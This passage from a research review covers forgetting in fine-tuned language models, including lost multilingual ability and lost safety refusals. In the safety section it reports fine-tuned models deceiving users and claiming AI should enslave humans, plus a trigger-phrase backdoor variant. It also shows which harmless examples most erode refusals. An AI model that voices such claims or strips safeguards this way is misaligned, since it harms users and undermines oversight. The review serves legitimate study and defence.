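Comprehension fell while translation improved, so a developer who tested only translation would have missed the loss. The translation gain may be partly due to formatting, because the original model sometimes began its output with a blank line and Ahuja and Blevins had to adjust the scoring for that. The joint run may have been more damaging for reasons other than the number of languages, since it also used a learning rate two and a half times as high and was allowed about three times as many steps.

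The model lost some of its ability to answer questions about a passage, but it did not lose English itself. English was one of the 32 training languages, and the model got slightly better at predicting English text, with perplexity falling from 11.9 to 11.5.

Comprehension and generation also depended on partly different layers. Ahuja and Blevins restored the jointly trained model's original weights six layers at a time. Restoring six middle layers raised comprehension by 5.9 points but lowered translation by 3.5, while restoring six late layers changed comprehension by only 0.4 points and lowered translation by 18.5. In the Austronesian copy, however, restoring those late layers reduced empty translations from 38.9% to 7.0% in a repeat run, so the effect on translation varied between models.

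Freezing the six middle layers during training on one family brought average comprehension to 71.1%, slightly above the original model's. Averaging the weights of the five single-family copies gave the same figure.

### How much old text to mix in

The usual protection is to mix some English into the new text. Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, tested what the English contributes by training Llama 2 7B on Basque with and without it. They evaluated the models on Basque exams and on puzzles that require no particular language. The prompt shows a few lines such as "85, 24, 63: 85", and the model has to work out that the answer is the largest number.

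| Training | Basque perplexity | Basque exams | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 23.64 | 27.4% | 44.7% |
| Basque only | 3.58 | 28.9% | 20.1% |
| 20% English throughout | 3.35 | 34.1% | 43.4% |
| English in the first tenth of training only | 3.08 | 35.1% | 42.9% |
| Basque only, with LoRA | 3.68 | 28.0% | 39.6% |
| Basque only, with weight averaging | 2.98 | 34.9% | 42.7% |

Trained without English, the model learned to predict Basque about as well as it did with English, but its exam score stayed close to the 25.6% expected from guessing. Its puzzle score dropped almost to zero in the first few training steps and only partly recovered. It had lost much of its ability to learn from examples in the prompt, which the exams also required. The same thing may have happened to Gemma, since the comprehension tests that Ahuja and Blevins used also put two solved examples in the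 prompt.

The damage came early, as the model trained without English moved further from its original weights in its first ten steps than the model trained with English did in the entire run. This explains why English was needed only during the first tenth of training. If its share stayed at 20% during that period, English made up 2% of all the training text.

Weight averaging needed no English at all. After each step, it mixes the updated weights $\theta'_t$ with the previous ones:

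$$\theta_t = 0.92\,\theta_{t-1} + 0.08\,\theta'_t$$

As written, this formula keeps 8% of each step, which is the same as lowering the learning rate by a factor of about 12. But when Elhady and colleagues also tried a learning rate ten times lower, the puzzle score reached only 29.4% and Basque perplexity rose to 8.29. The two results are hard to reconcile unless the method they ran differed from the formula, so the case for weight averaging needs checking.

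Including English in the training data did not always prevent the drop. With 20% English, the puzzle score still fell to 32.6% after training on Arabic and 30.8% after training on Indonesian. Llama 3.1, however, kept its puzzle score at about 41% even when trained on Basque alone, perhaps because it already predicted Basque fairly well. None of these tests measured the models' English directly.

Developers use different proportions of English. *Dicta-LM 3.0* (2026) describes Hebrew models trained with 25% English, and *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) uses about 40% English for the same language. *EstLLM* (2026), which adapts Llama 3.1 to Estonian, replays computer code and mathematics as well as English. Its developers didn't have Llama's original training data, so they approximated the mixture from Meta's published description.

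### Adding new words to the vocabulary

A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, often splits words from a rarely seen language into many short pieces. Developers can add longer tokens for that language so that its text takes fewer tokens. This hardly changes how English text is split. *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025) added up to 8,000 tokens to Llama 3's vocabulary for each of 70 languages, and on average at least 99.6% of English sentences were still split as before.

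The training that follows can still do harm. *LangMAP* (2026) compared several tokenizers while adapting two small models to one language at a time. Adding tokens gave the best predictions of text in the new language, with slightly worse results in English. Scores on an English comprehension test differed more between the adapted and original models than between tokenizers, so the extra training mattered more than the vocabulary.

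The mechanism that Han and colleagues identified could explain some of the decline in English. Text written largely in new tokens contains fewer of the old ones, and training would push the output vectors of the missing tokens away. Nobody has tested this for added vocabulary. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) reports almost no forgetting of English with its own method of adding Spanish, German and Arabic words to a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, but it used only 1,000 training examples per language. Liu and Niehues's results suggest that training on so few examples should cause little forgetting.

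### Languages lost through legal and medical training

A model can lose multilingual ability even when its training isn't meant to change its languages. *CapTrack* trained models on a mixture of general examples and legal or medical ones. It measured multilingual robustness by accuracy on school mathematics problems and other tasks in several languages. Multilingual robustness fell more than any other ability in the group that *CapTrack* defines as what a model can do with an ideal prompt.

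The relative decline was about 9% under DPO and reached 29.4% for the Llama models after SFT. Qwen models also declined, while Gemma models were largely unaffected. Model size had no consistent effect.

A general decline in mathematical ability does not seem to explain the multilingual losses, even though some of the tests are mathematics problems. After SFT, Gemma got worse at mathematics but largely kept its multilingual scores, while Qwen did the reverse. Llama also largely kept its ability to follow instructions about which language to reply in, so answering in the wrong language is unlikely to explain its losses. The scores don't show whether the models misunderstood the questions or reasoned less well in those languages.

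### Do low-resource languages lose more?

A low-resource language is one with little text available for training. A model might learn such a language less firmly and therefore forget it more easily, as with half-known facts. This can be tested on the 22 languages that Ahuja and Blevins left out of training. The comprehension questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%. The last column shows how much of its score above 25% the jointly trained model lost.

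| Untrained languages | Before | After | Loss (pp) | Share of above-chance score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalan | 75.2% | 60.0% | 15.2 | 30% |
| Polish, Czech and four others | 72.5% | 59.8% | 12.7 | 27% |
| Swedish, Norwegian and Icelandic | 72.2% | 59.2% | 13.0 | 28% |
| Urdu, Gujarati and five others | 57.6% | 47.6% | 10.0 | 31% |
| Māori, Malagasy and three others | 48.7% | 38.3% | 10.4 | 44% |

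The model lost more percentage points on the better-known European languages because it started with higher scores on them. Relative to its starting scores, it lost the most on the group that includes Māori and Malagasy. Perplexity on that group's text also doubled, from 14.0 to 28.4, a much larger rise than in any other group. Copies of the model trained on one family at a time lost 5.5 points on this group, compared with 1.5 to 2.3 on the others.

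Low-resource languages can lose much less when they are included in the training. After joint training, comprehension fell by only 2 points in Javanese, compared with 13.9 in English, presumably because the model still had a lot to learn about Javanese.

Khelli and colleagues grouped their 52 languages by vitality, a rating of how secure a language's use is, and found little sign that low-vitality languages were at a disadvantage. Training on the languages in sequence rather than all together lowered performance by 9.7 points in the low-vitality group, 8.2 in the middle group and 9.2 in the high-vitality group. However, vitality is only a loose guide to how much text a language has, and every language had the same number of training examples.

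Script made a clearer difference. Models were more prone to forget languages in non-Latin scripts, even Chinese and Japanese, which have plenty of text. Khelli and colleagues suggest that models retain Latin-script languages better because those languages share more tokens. The 2022 summarisation study also found worse forgetting in Russian and Thai than in French and Vietnamese, which use Latin script.

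Models therefore probably lose a larger share of their ability in low-resource languages when the new training leaves those languages out, but the best evidence comes from one 4-billion-parameter model. The languages in its worst-affected group are only distantly related to one another, and Google hasn't published how much text in each language Gemma was trained on. A fairer test would use a model with public pre-training data and compare related languages in the same script that differ mainly in how much of their text the model was trained on.

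## Safety alignment: refusals lost through ordinary fine-tuning

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, such as one for a working computer virus, and to avoid insults and stereotypes in their other replies. This safety alignment usually comes near the end of training, and any later fine-tuning can disturb it. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot fine-tuned to tutor high-school pupils. The fine-tuning data contains nothing harmful, but the tutor may answer requests that the original model would have refused. The company that fine-tuned it may not notice, because it trusted the original safety training.

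People can also fine-tune a model deliberately to remove its safeguards. This can remove them more completely than ordinary fine-tuning does by accident, but only the accidental losses count as catastrophic forgetting.

### Counting harmful answers

Most studies send a model a fixed list of harmful requests before and after fine-tuning and measure the share it answers. Papers call this share the attack success rate, even when nobody has attacked the model. Qi, Zeng and colleagues wrote 330 requests covering 11 kinds of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 (harmless) to 5 (fully harmful), and their harmfulness rate is the share that scored 5.

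A simpler method searches each reply for phrases such as "I cannot" and counts any reply without one as harmful. *What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024) compared this method with a judge model on the same replies. For one fine-tuned model, the phrase search counted 94.6% of replies as harmful, and the judge counted 71.0%. The judge gave lower scores to vague and repetitive replies, which contain no refusal but wouldn't help anyone do harm.

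Scoring by a judge has weaknesses too. The harmfulness rate leaves out partly harmful replies that score 2, 3 or 4. It also mixes whether a model complies with how capable it is, since a model that complies but writes nonsense scores as safe. Before-and-after comparisons within one study are much more reliable than comparisons between studies. In Qi, Zeng and colleagues' test, Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat had a harmfulness rate of 16.1% after one pass through Alpaca, the set of everyday instructions. In He, Xia and Henderson's test the figure was 34.6%, with different requests, a different judge and possibly a different learning rate.

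The system prompt affects how often a model refuses, so Qi, Zeng and colleagues used the same one before and after each round of fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that fine-tuning also makes safety test results less consistent.

### Refusals lost to harmless data

Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat for one epoch on popular datasets with no harmful content. Alpaca and Dolly contain everyday instructions, and LLaVA-Instruct contains instructions about images. The researchers used the officially recommended settings for Llama.

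| Model | Training data | Harmfulness rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

After training on Alpaca, Llama gave fully harmful answers to about 53 of the 330 requests, up from one. It still refused or deflected most of the requests.

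Later work found that ordinary fine-tuning also made newer open models less safe. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial safety losses in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after LoRA training on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found that harmful answers became more common as training on mathematics or code continued, although the increase was smaller than with harmful data.

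Reasoning models may lose more of their safety alignment. In Huang and colleagues' safety-tax experiments, one model gave harmful answers far more often after reasoning training than before. Part of that rise could come from fuller answers, since a model that reasons at length may do better at harmful requests it was already willing to attempt.

The losses under DPO are smaller. *CapTrack* measured refusals with HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, and found that DPO on a mixture of legal and general data lowered the refusal rate by 1.1% in Qwen models and 7.1% in Llama models, with no clear effect of model size. These are relative changes, and even a small fall in refusals can mean a large increase in harmful answers. If a model refused 98% of harmful requests before training, a 7.1% relative fall would leave it refusing 91%, and its rate of harmful answers would more than quadruple,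 from 2% to 9%.

General post-training data lowered refusals more than the legal mixture did, so specialist material didn't cause the drop. But SFT made the Llama and Gemma models much more likely to decline under-specified requests, so fine-tuning doesn't make models less cautious in every respect.

### The opening words of a reply

Training on recipes and summaries can affect how a model treats a request for malware. The best-known explanation is that safety training mostly changes the first few words of a reply. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) observed that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

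They then tested the pre-trained Llama model, which has had no safety training. Its harmfulness rate was 68.6% when it replied freely and 2.1% when they made its replies begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". The model had already learned how to continue a refusal, so safety training needed to do little more than make such an opening likely.

A short formula shows why that is enough to pass a safety test. The probability of a harmful answer $h$ to request $x$ is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest:

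$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x)\; P(h_{\text{rest}} \mid x, h_1)$$

Training can bring the product close to zero by lowering the first factor without changing the second. To check whether it does, Qi, Panda and colleagues compared the predictions of chat models and their pre-trained versions along the text of harmful answers. The predictions differed far more over the first few tokens than later on. Safety training data encourage this pattern because people who write example refusals don't start with a harmful answer and then change course. RL encourages it too, because a model soon learns to open with a refusal and so rarely produces the harmful openings that would be penalized.

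If refusal depends on a few tokens, fine-tuning can undo it by changing those tokens. Replies in ordinary instruction data start with the answer, which trains the model to do the same. Qi, Panda and colleagues tested this account by limiting how far fine-tuning could move the first five tokens. In their method, the usual gradient for each token is multiplied by a weight

$$w_t = \frac{2}{1 + r_t^{\,\beta_t}}$$

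where $r_t$ is the probability the model now gives to the correct token divided by the probability the original chat model gave it. (This is a rearrangement of their formula.) The weight is 1 at the start. The constant $\beta_t$ was 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 after that. Once training has made the third token ten times as likely as before, its weight is 2/101, or about 0.02, and learning there almost stops. For the twentieth token the weight would still be 0.89.

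| Model and training data | Harmful answers: before | Standard SFT | Protected openings | Task score: standard SFT | Task score: protected openings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, summaries | 1.5% | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, database queries | 1.5% | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, GSM8K | 1.5% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, summaries | 1.8% | 2.0% | 2.4% | 51.5 | 51.9 |
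| Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, database queries | 1.8% | 2.8% | 2.4% | 99.2 | 98.6 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, GSM8K | 1.8% | 2.9% | 1.7% | 63.3 | 63.6 |

In Llama, protecting the openings prevented most of the loss. It lowered task performance only slightly except in mathematics, where fine-tuning raised the original model's score of 25.5 by 11.9 points with the protection and 16.2 without it.

This account doesn't fully explain the Gemma results. Gemma's safety training was just as concentrated on the opening words, and the model began 96.7% of its replies to harmful requests with "I am unable". Yet fine-tuning on harmless data barely affected its safety. Shallow safety training may make it possible for a model to lose its refusals, but some other factor must determine whether it does.

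Safety training can also reach further into a reply. Qi, Panda and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on replies that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. Given a reply that already contained 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the original model continued harmfully in 57.0% of cases and the retrained one in 4.5%. The retrained model also lost less safety after fine-tuning on harmless data. The retraining lowered its win rate on a test of general helpfulness from 51.8% to 49.5%. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) extended safety training further into the reply by changing the DPO stage. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, its method suppressed harmful text 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO.

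### Harmless data that act like harmful data

He, Xia and Henderson proposed another explanation, that an innocent training example could push a model's weights in much the same direction as a harmful one. They compared Alpaca and Dolly examples with a few known harmful ones, using both the model's internal representation of each example and the gradient each would produce. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 examples at a time and tested it with 520 harmful requests.

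| The 100 harmless examples | Harmful answers after Alpaca | Harmful answers after Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| Representations most like harmful examples | 71.0% | 31.8% |
| Gradients most like harmful answers and least like refusals | 66.5% | 53.3% |
| Gradients least like harmful answers and most like refusals | 3.8% | 17.5% |

The original model gave no harmful answers to these requests, so the same number of harmless examples from the same dataset could leave its safety nearly intact or remove most of it. Results also varied a lot between runs. The 13.0% for random examples is an average over five runs, with a standard deviation of 8.6 points.

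When the researchers used gradients to rank examples, the ranking worked only if it considered both similarity to harmful answers and distance from refusals. When they ranked on similarity alone, the Dolly examples least like harmful answers did far more damage than those most like them (47.9% against 4.9%). One possible reason is that a harmful answer and a refusal to the same request share part of their gradient, and the comparison with refusals removes the shared part.

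This account fits the one about opening words, because He, Xia and Henderson calculated their gradients from only the first ten tokens of each reply. Training on a reply that starts answering immediately, as a numbered list does, makes the model less likely to open with "I cannot". The most damaging examples were often lists, bullet points or mathematics.

The evidence on mathematics is mixed, however. He, Xia and Henderson found that randomly chosen mathematics data damaged safety more than randomly chosen general instructions. In Qi, Panda and colleagues' experiment, the mathematics dataset GSM8K damaged Llama's safety less than summaries or database queries did. The studies used different training settings, and the subject of the data may matter less than how its answers begin. *Secure LLM Fine-Tuning via Safety-Aware Probing* (2025) claims more broadly that the directions that improve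 a model at a task tend to overlap with those that make it more harmful.

### Safety training first or last

Both explanations concern fine-tuning a model that is already aligned. In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested whether the order of safety and ability training matters. They trained the pre-trained Llama 2 7B on a safety task and a general-ability task, one after the other, in both orders. The safety tasks were recognising toxic statements about groups of people, answering questions designed to expose stereotypes, and replying gracefully to criticism of an unsafe remark. The ability tasks were answering school science questions and two sets of common-sense questions. Each dataset had 2,261 examples.

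Averaged over the nine pairings, accuracy on the safety task fell by 17.9 points when the model was trained on it first, while accuracy on the ability task fell by only 3.8 points when the order was reversed. The largest drop was on the stereotype questions, where accuracy fell by 43.5 points after training on science. Accuracy on the replies to criticism never fell by more than 4.4 points.

The safety score fell further partly because it started further above chance. After training, the model scored about 61% on a set of yes-or-no common-sense questions, where guessing would score 50%. Training on toxic statements then lowered that score by 9.3 points, nearly to chance. When the training order was reversed, accuracy at recognizing toxic statements fell from about 91% to 53%, also close to chance.

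Ung and colleagues explain the pattern by the shape of the loss around the point where training on the first task ends. Close to a minimum the gradient is nearly zero, so the curvature decides how much the old loss rises when the weights move by $\Delta\theta$:

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} H\,\Delta\theta \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho(H)\,\|\Delta\theta\|^2$$

Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the old loss, and $\rho(H)$ is the curvature in its steepest direction. When $\rho(H)$ is large, the minimum is narrow, and a small change in the weights can raise the old loss a lot. Training on toxic statements and on stereotypes ended in narrower minima than training on the ability tasks, and curvature accounted for 85% of the variation in forgetting. Training on replies to criticism, which is also a safety task, ended in a wide minimum, and little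 of it was forgotten. So the sharpness of the minimum seems to matter more than the subject of the task.

These tasks don't measure refusals. Ung and colleagues avoided a chat model because its refusals would have interfered with the tests. Their results make it plausible that safety training should come last, but a company that fine-tunes a finished chat model can follow that order only by adding its own safety training afterward.

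Other explanations concern the weights as a whole. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises two of them. In one, a model returns towards its pre-trained state because pre-training used so much more data. In the other, safe models occupy a limited "safe basin" of weight settings. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism that directs harmful requests towards a refusal.

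### How much is due to training settings

The bound above grows with the square of how far the weights move, so fine-tuning that moves them less should preserve more of the safety alignment. Qi, Zeng and colleagues had already found that higher learning rates and smaller batches (fewer examples per update) generally did more damage. *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) argues that the damage often comes from poor training settings rather than an unavoidable trade-off.

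One study fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.2-1B and reduced harmful answers from 16% to about 5% by carefully choosing the learning rate, batch size and number of steps. It also reports that keeping a running average of the weights during training, which holds the model closer to its starting point, improved safety with similar performance on the new task.

This is good evidence that careful developers can avoid some of the published losses. But it is harsh to call the settings behind the original result "careless", since Qi, Zeng and colleagues followed the official guidelines for Llama 2. A rate of 5% is also well above the 0.3% they measured before fine-tuning, and the evidence comes from two fairly small models of one family.

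Studies disagree about whether longer fine-tuning produces more harmful answers. In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, harmful answers and task accuracy both rose with each additional epoch. Qi, Zeng and colleagues saw no steady increase in harmful answers on Alpaca. They suspected that overfitting had made the model worse at answering all requests, including harmful ones, so that it could look safer because it was less capable.

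### Emergent misalignment

Besides weakening refusals, fine-tuning can cause harmful behavior unrelated to the training task. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user about the flaws. When asked questions unrelated to programming, the model then claimed that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively. According to Nature Asia's summary of a later paper on the effect, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of unrelated questions, while the original never did.

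Lost refusals and emergent misalignment can occur separately. A model that has lost its refusals answers harmful requests. An emergently misaligned model may give harmful answers to innocent questions, and *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that it can still refuse direct harmful requests. Emergent misalignment also appears in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models trained on narrow datasets of bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports.

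Whether a particular case is a loss or new learning depends on evidence that a harmfulness rate can't supply. Three comparisons would help:

| Comparison | What a loss predicts | What new learning predicts |
|---|---|---|
| With the model before its safety training | The behaviour moves back towards that model's | The model does things that version rarely did |
| With training data of the same form but a different meaning | Similar damage | Damage that depends on the meaning |
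| With and without a cue from the training data | Damage in both cases | Damage mainly when the cue is present |

Emergent misalignment looks like new learning rather than forgetting. It did not appear when the training prompts asked for insecure code for a computer security class, even though the model was still learning to write flawed code. A model trained to write insecure code only after a trigger phrase became misaligned only when the phrase was present, and otherwise kept its ordinary good behaviour.

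In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that misaligned models usually scored significantly differently from the pre-trained model, so they had not simply reverted to it. But the two sets of scores showed signs of correlation. The internal activity of the original models on the test questions also predicted how aligned the answers would be after fine-tuning. The misalignment therefore seems to build on tendencies the models already had.

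Refusals lost through fine-tuning on harmless data are harder to classify. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, Llama's harmfulness rate was 16.1%, between the chat model's 0.3% and the pre-trained model's 68.6%, which is consistent with a partial return to pre-trained behavior. But in He, Xia and Henderson's experiment, the damage depended greatly on which examples were chosen. Instruction data may teach a model to comply with every request, so the model would be learning a new habit as well as losing an old one. Qi, Zeng and colleagues mention both forgetting and a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness.

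Fine-tuning might reduce refusals by displacing the earlier training or by teaching the model to comply. To test which, researchers could fine-tune one copy of a chat model on instructions with helpful answers and another on the same amount of plain prose, moving the weights equally far in both. If refusals fell equally in both copies, the cause would be displacement. If they fell only in the copy trained on instructions, that copy would have learned to comply.

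### Keeping refusals while learning a task

*Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2025) analyses two kinds of remedy: adding safety examples to the training data, which amounts to rehearsal, and keeping the weights near those of the aligned model, which amounts to regularisation.

Adding safety examples to the fine-tuning data is simple but only partly preserves refusals. Qi, Zeng and colleagues mixed harmful requests paired with refusals into Alpaca and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on the mixture. The model's harmfulness rate was 31.8% without these examples, 21.8% with 250, 19.7% with 500 and 22.1% with 1,000. The last figure is about four times the 5.5% rate before fine-tuning. They suggest that a few refusals learned by supervised fine-tuning can't replace the reinforcement learning behind the original alignment. They didn't measure whether the added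 examples made the model less useful.

Filtering the training data avoids some of the damage without adding anything to the data. Fine-tuning on He, Xia and Henderson's least harmful Alpaca examples left a rate of only 3.8%, but a developer who needs the model to write lists can't remove every list. Wang, Li and colleagues, in *Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment*, select data by comparing the whole set with safe and harmful reference sets, instead of judging each example alone.

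Restricting changes to the weights also limits some learning. In *CapTrack*, lowering the LoRA rank reduced forgetting but, like merging models, weakened the gains in law. More targeted methods restrict only the changes that affect safety. *RefusalGuard* preserves the internal structure that produces refusals. It reports much better safety than plain LoRA after fine-tuning on GSM8K, with competitive scores in mathematics.

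*ASCENT* (2026) points out that such methods usually identify the safety-related part of the network once, before training, although it may shift as the model changes. *ASCENT* therefore estimates the effect of updates on safety as training proceeds. If $S(\theta)$ is a measure of safety, a small update $\Delta\theta$ changes it by roughly

$$S(\theta+\Delta\theta) - S(\theta) \approx \nabla S(\theta)\cdot\Delta\theta$$

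The method looks for an update as close as possible to the one the task calls for, but penalizes updates that make this product negative. It also periodically recalibrates the model for safety. Its developers report the best safety and task performance in every setting they tested, but independent researchers have yet to confirm these results.

*Beyond Average Safety* (2026) criticizes the usual penalty on average safety loss because it allows a model to become unsafe on some requests if it becomes much safer on others, just as an average score can hide forgotten facts. The paper proposes limiting how often safety gets worse instead.

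*Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* compared several defences that act during fine-tuning, including the protected openings of Qi, Panda and colleagues. Some delayed the loss of safety considerably, but harmful answers kept increasing with all of them as training continued. Developers therefore can't rely on these defences alone and should rerun the safety tests on the finished model, as Qi, Zeng and colleagues recommend.

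### Which refusals go first

The loss of safety also varies by kind of request, which a single harmfulness rate doesn't show. After harmless fine-tuning, both models that Qi, Zeng and colleagues tested lost more safety on malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than on other categories. The pattern recurred across datasets, so it is unlikely to be noise. The original safety data may have covered those categories less well, or the pre-training text may have contained more about them.

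Ung and colleagues found that forgetting affects some groups of people more than others. They define biased forgetting as the drop in performance for one group minus the average drop. After training on common-sense questions, the model's ability to recognise toxic statements fell by up to 10.1 points more for statements about one group than on average. Statements about Muslims were the worst affected after all three ability tasks, and those about Jewish and Native American people were also among the five worst affected of the 13 groups.

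We don't know whether fine-tuning removes refusals faster in some languages than in others, because the main studies score refusals by category of harm or as a single total. The closest evidence is the rise in toxicity on Chinese prompts in Li and Lee's experiment, which may not have been caused by forgetting. Refusals are plausibly easier to lose in languages with little safety training data. A test would need to give a model the same harmful requests in many languages before and after fine-tuning. It would also need to check that the model still understood them, since a model that no longer understands a request in Māori would give fewer harmful answers without being any safer.

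## Is the lost ability erased or only out of reach?

A model that used to place Milan in Italy and now places it in Greece may have lost the fact, or it may still hold the fact and no longer produce it. If the fact is gone, the developer has to teach it again, perhaps without the original data. If it is only out of reach, a different prompt or a brief repair could bring it back. The two claims are:

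- Erasure: the fine-tuned weights no longer hold the ability, so nobody could recover it from them without supplying it again.
- Inaccessibility: the weights still hold the ability, but the model doesn't use it when given an ordinary prompt.

A model can have both kinds of loss. Of a thousand forgotten facts, for example, 300 might be erased and 700 only out of reach. Recovering an ability can prove that the weights still held it, but failing to recover it proves little, because a better method might succeed.

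### The case for erasure

If new training overwrites the weights that old abilities depend on, it should erase those abilities. Kaplan and colleagues propose that fine-tuning distorts the model's representations of facts it learned in pre-training. The case for erasure is clearest when a model has no spare capacity and must overwrite old information to store new information, as in the small model that could improve its Spanish only by losing English.

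Kaplan and colleagues also allow that fine-tuning may damage recall without erasing the knowledge. Their associative memory, a sum over stored facts, shows how that could happen. Learning new facts adds terms to the sum and leaves the old ones in place. Suppose that, as the answer for Milan, Italy scores 1.00 and Greece 0.60, and that new facts about similar names lower Italy's score to 0.85 and raise Greece's to 0.90. The model now answers Greece, although most of what it stored about Milan and Italy is still there.

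If most forgotten facts are like this, the old answer should usually still rank a close second, which researchers could check by recording its rank. As the model learns more new facts, the disturbance grows until the right answer is no more likely than many wrong ones. The fact is then lost for practical purposes, so in this account the change from out of reach to erased is gradual.

### The argument from recovery

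The argument for inaccessibility has three premises:

1. If an ability returns after a change that supplies no information about it, the weights must have held it.
2. A new prompt, a few training steps on other data or an edit to the weights can be a change of this kind.
3. Lost abilities do return after such changes.

It follows that those abilities were not erased.

Recovery is stronger evidence of retention for isolated facts than for skills. A model can't infer the birth year of an invented person from anything else it knows, so if it can give the year again, its weights must have held it. But it may be able to rebuild a skill from other skills. A model that had entirely lost long division might work it out again from multiplication and subtraction, so its recovery would show only that it had kept those two skills.

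Most of the disagreement is about whether a change supplies information, which has to be checked each time. Solved examples in a prompt, for instance, contain information about the task.

If accuracy falls from 80% to 40% and a repair brings it back to 70%, the ability behind the last 10 points could be erased or still out of reach. The 70% may also include questions that the original model got wrong, so researchers should check whether the repaired model correctly answers the questions that the original got right.

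### Recovering an ability with a different prompt

A changed prompt is the cleanest of these tests, because it leaves the weights alone. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, argue that a language model infers from the prompt which task it faces, and that fine-tuning skews this inference towards the tasks in the fine-tuning data. As Harmon and colleagues summarise their result, fine-tuning does this rather than erasing capabilities. We can write the idea as a sum over the tasks $t$ that the prompt might be asking for:

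$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_t P(t \mid \text{prompt})\; P(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}, t)$$

Suppose a prompt shows three solved puzzles and asks for the solution to a fourth. The original model has an 80% chance of treating the prompt as a pattern to continue and a 20% chance of treating it as an instruction to reply to. It solves 90% of puzzles when it continues the pattern and none when it doesn't, so its accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. If fine-tuning on instructions reverses the two probabilities, accuracy falls to 0.2 × 0.9, or 18%, even though the model is still just as good at continuing patterns.

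A prompt that looks less like the fine-tuning data but needs the same skill, such as a translation of the original prompt, could shift the probabilities back. Kotha and colleagues found that altered prompts recovered in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Llama 2 lost much of this ability when researchers trained it on Basque alone, and also when a different group trained it on six tasks in a row. Altered prompts would be worth trying on those models.

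A new prompt may also raise the fine-tuned model's score for reasons unrelated to forgetting. If it raises the original model's score by 10 points too, 10 points of the fine-tuned model's improvement don't reflect recovered ability. A fair test therefore checks whether the gap between the two models is smaller under the new prompt than under the old one.

### Right answers that score as wrong

Some apparent losses are scoring errors, in which the model still gives the right answer but the scoring program misses it. For example, the programming models sometimes put the answer inside code or give a number instead of a letter. The OpenCodeReasoner models, which learned to reason about code, had consistently high forgetting scores. After reading individual replies, Harmon and colleagues concluded that these scores depend heavily on how the scoring program extracts answers.

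A poorly formatted reply doesn't always contain a right answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct also had high forgetting scores, mainly because it followed the prompt poorly. It sometimes produced random text in several languages, which may contain no answer.

A model that can't keep to a requested format has lost instruction following rather than a fact. Counting the failure as factual forgetting overstates how much knowledge the model has lost and hides the decline in instruction following. Researchers can separate the two losses by having a person or another model check whether each reply marked wrong contains the right answer.

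### Facts a model holds but does not state

A model can hold a fact and still answer wrongly, even without fine-tuning. Kaplan and colleagues cite several studies in which models encoded more facts than they expressed, including *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben-David and colleagues, 2025).

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes facts that a model never stored (empty shelves) from facts it stored but can't reach (lost keys). Its benchmark, WikiProfile, is designed to tell the two apart. The leading models had stored nearly all the facts in the benchmark but often failed to recall them. Larger models stored more of the facts, but recall failures remained common. Letting a model think before it answered recovered a substantial share of the facts it would otherwise have missed.

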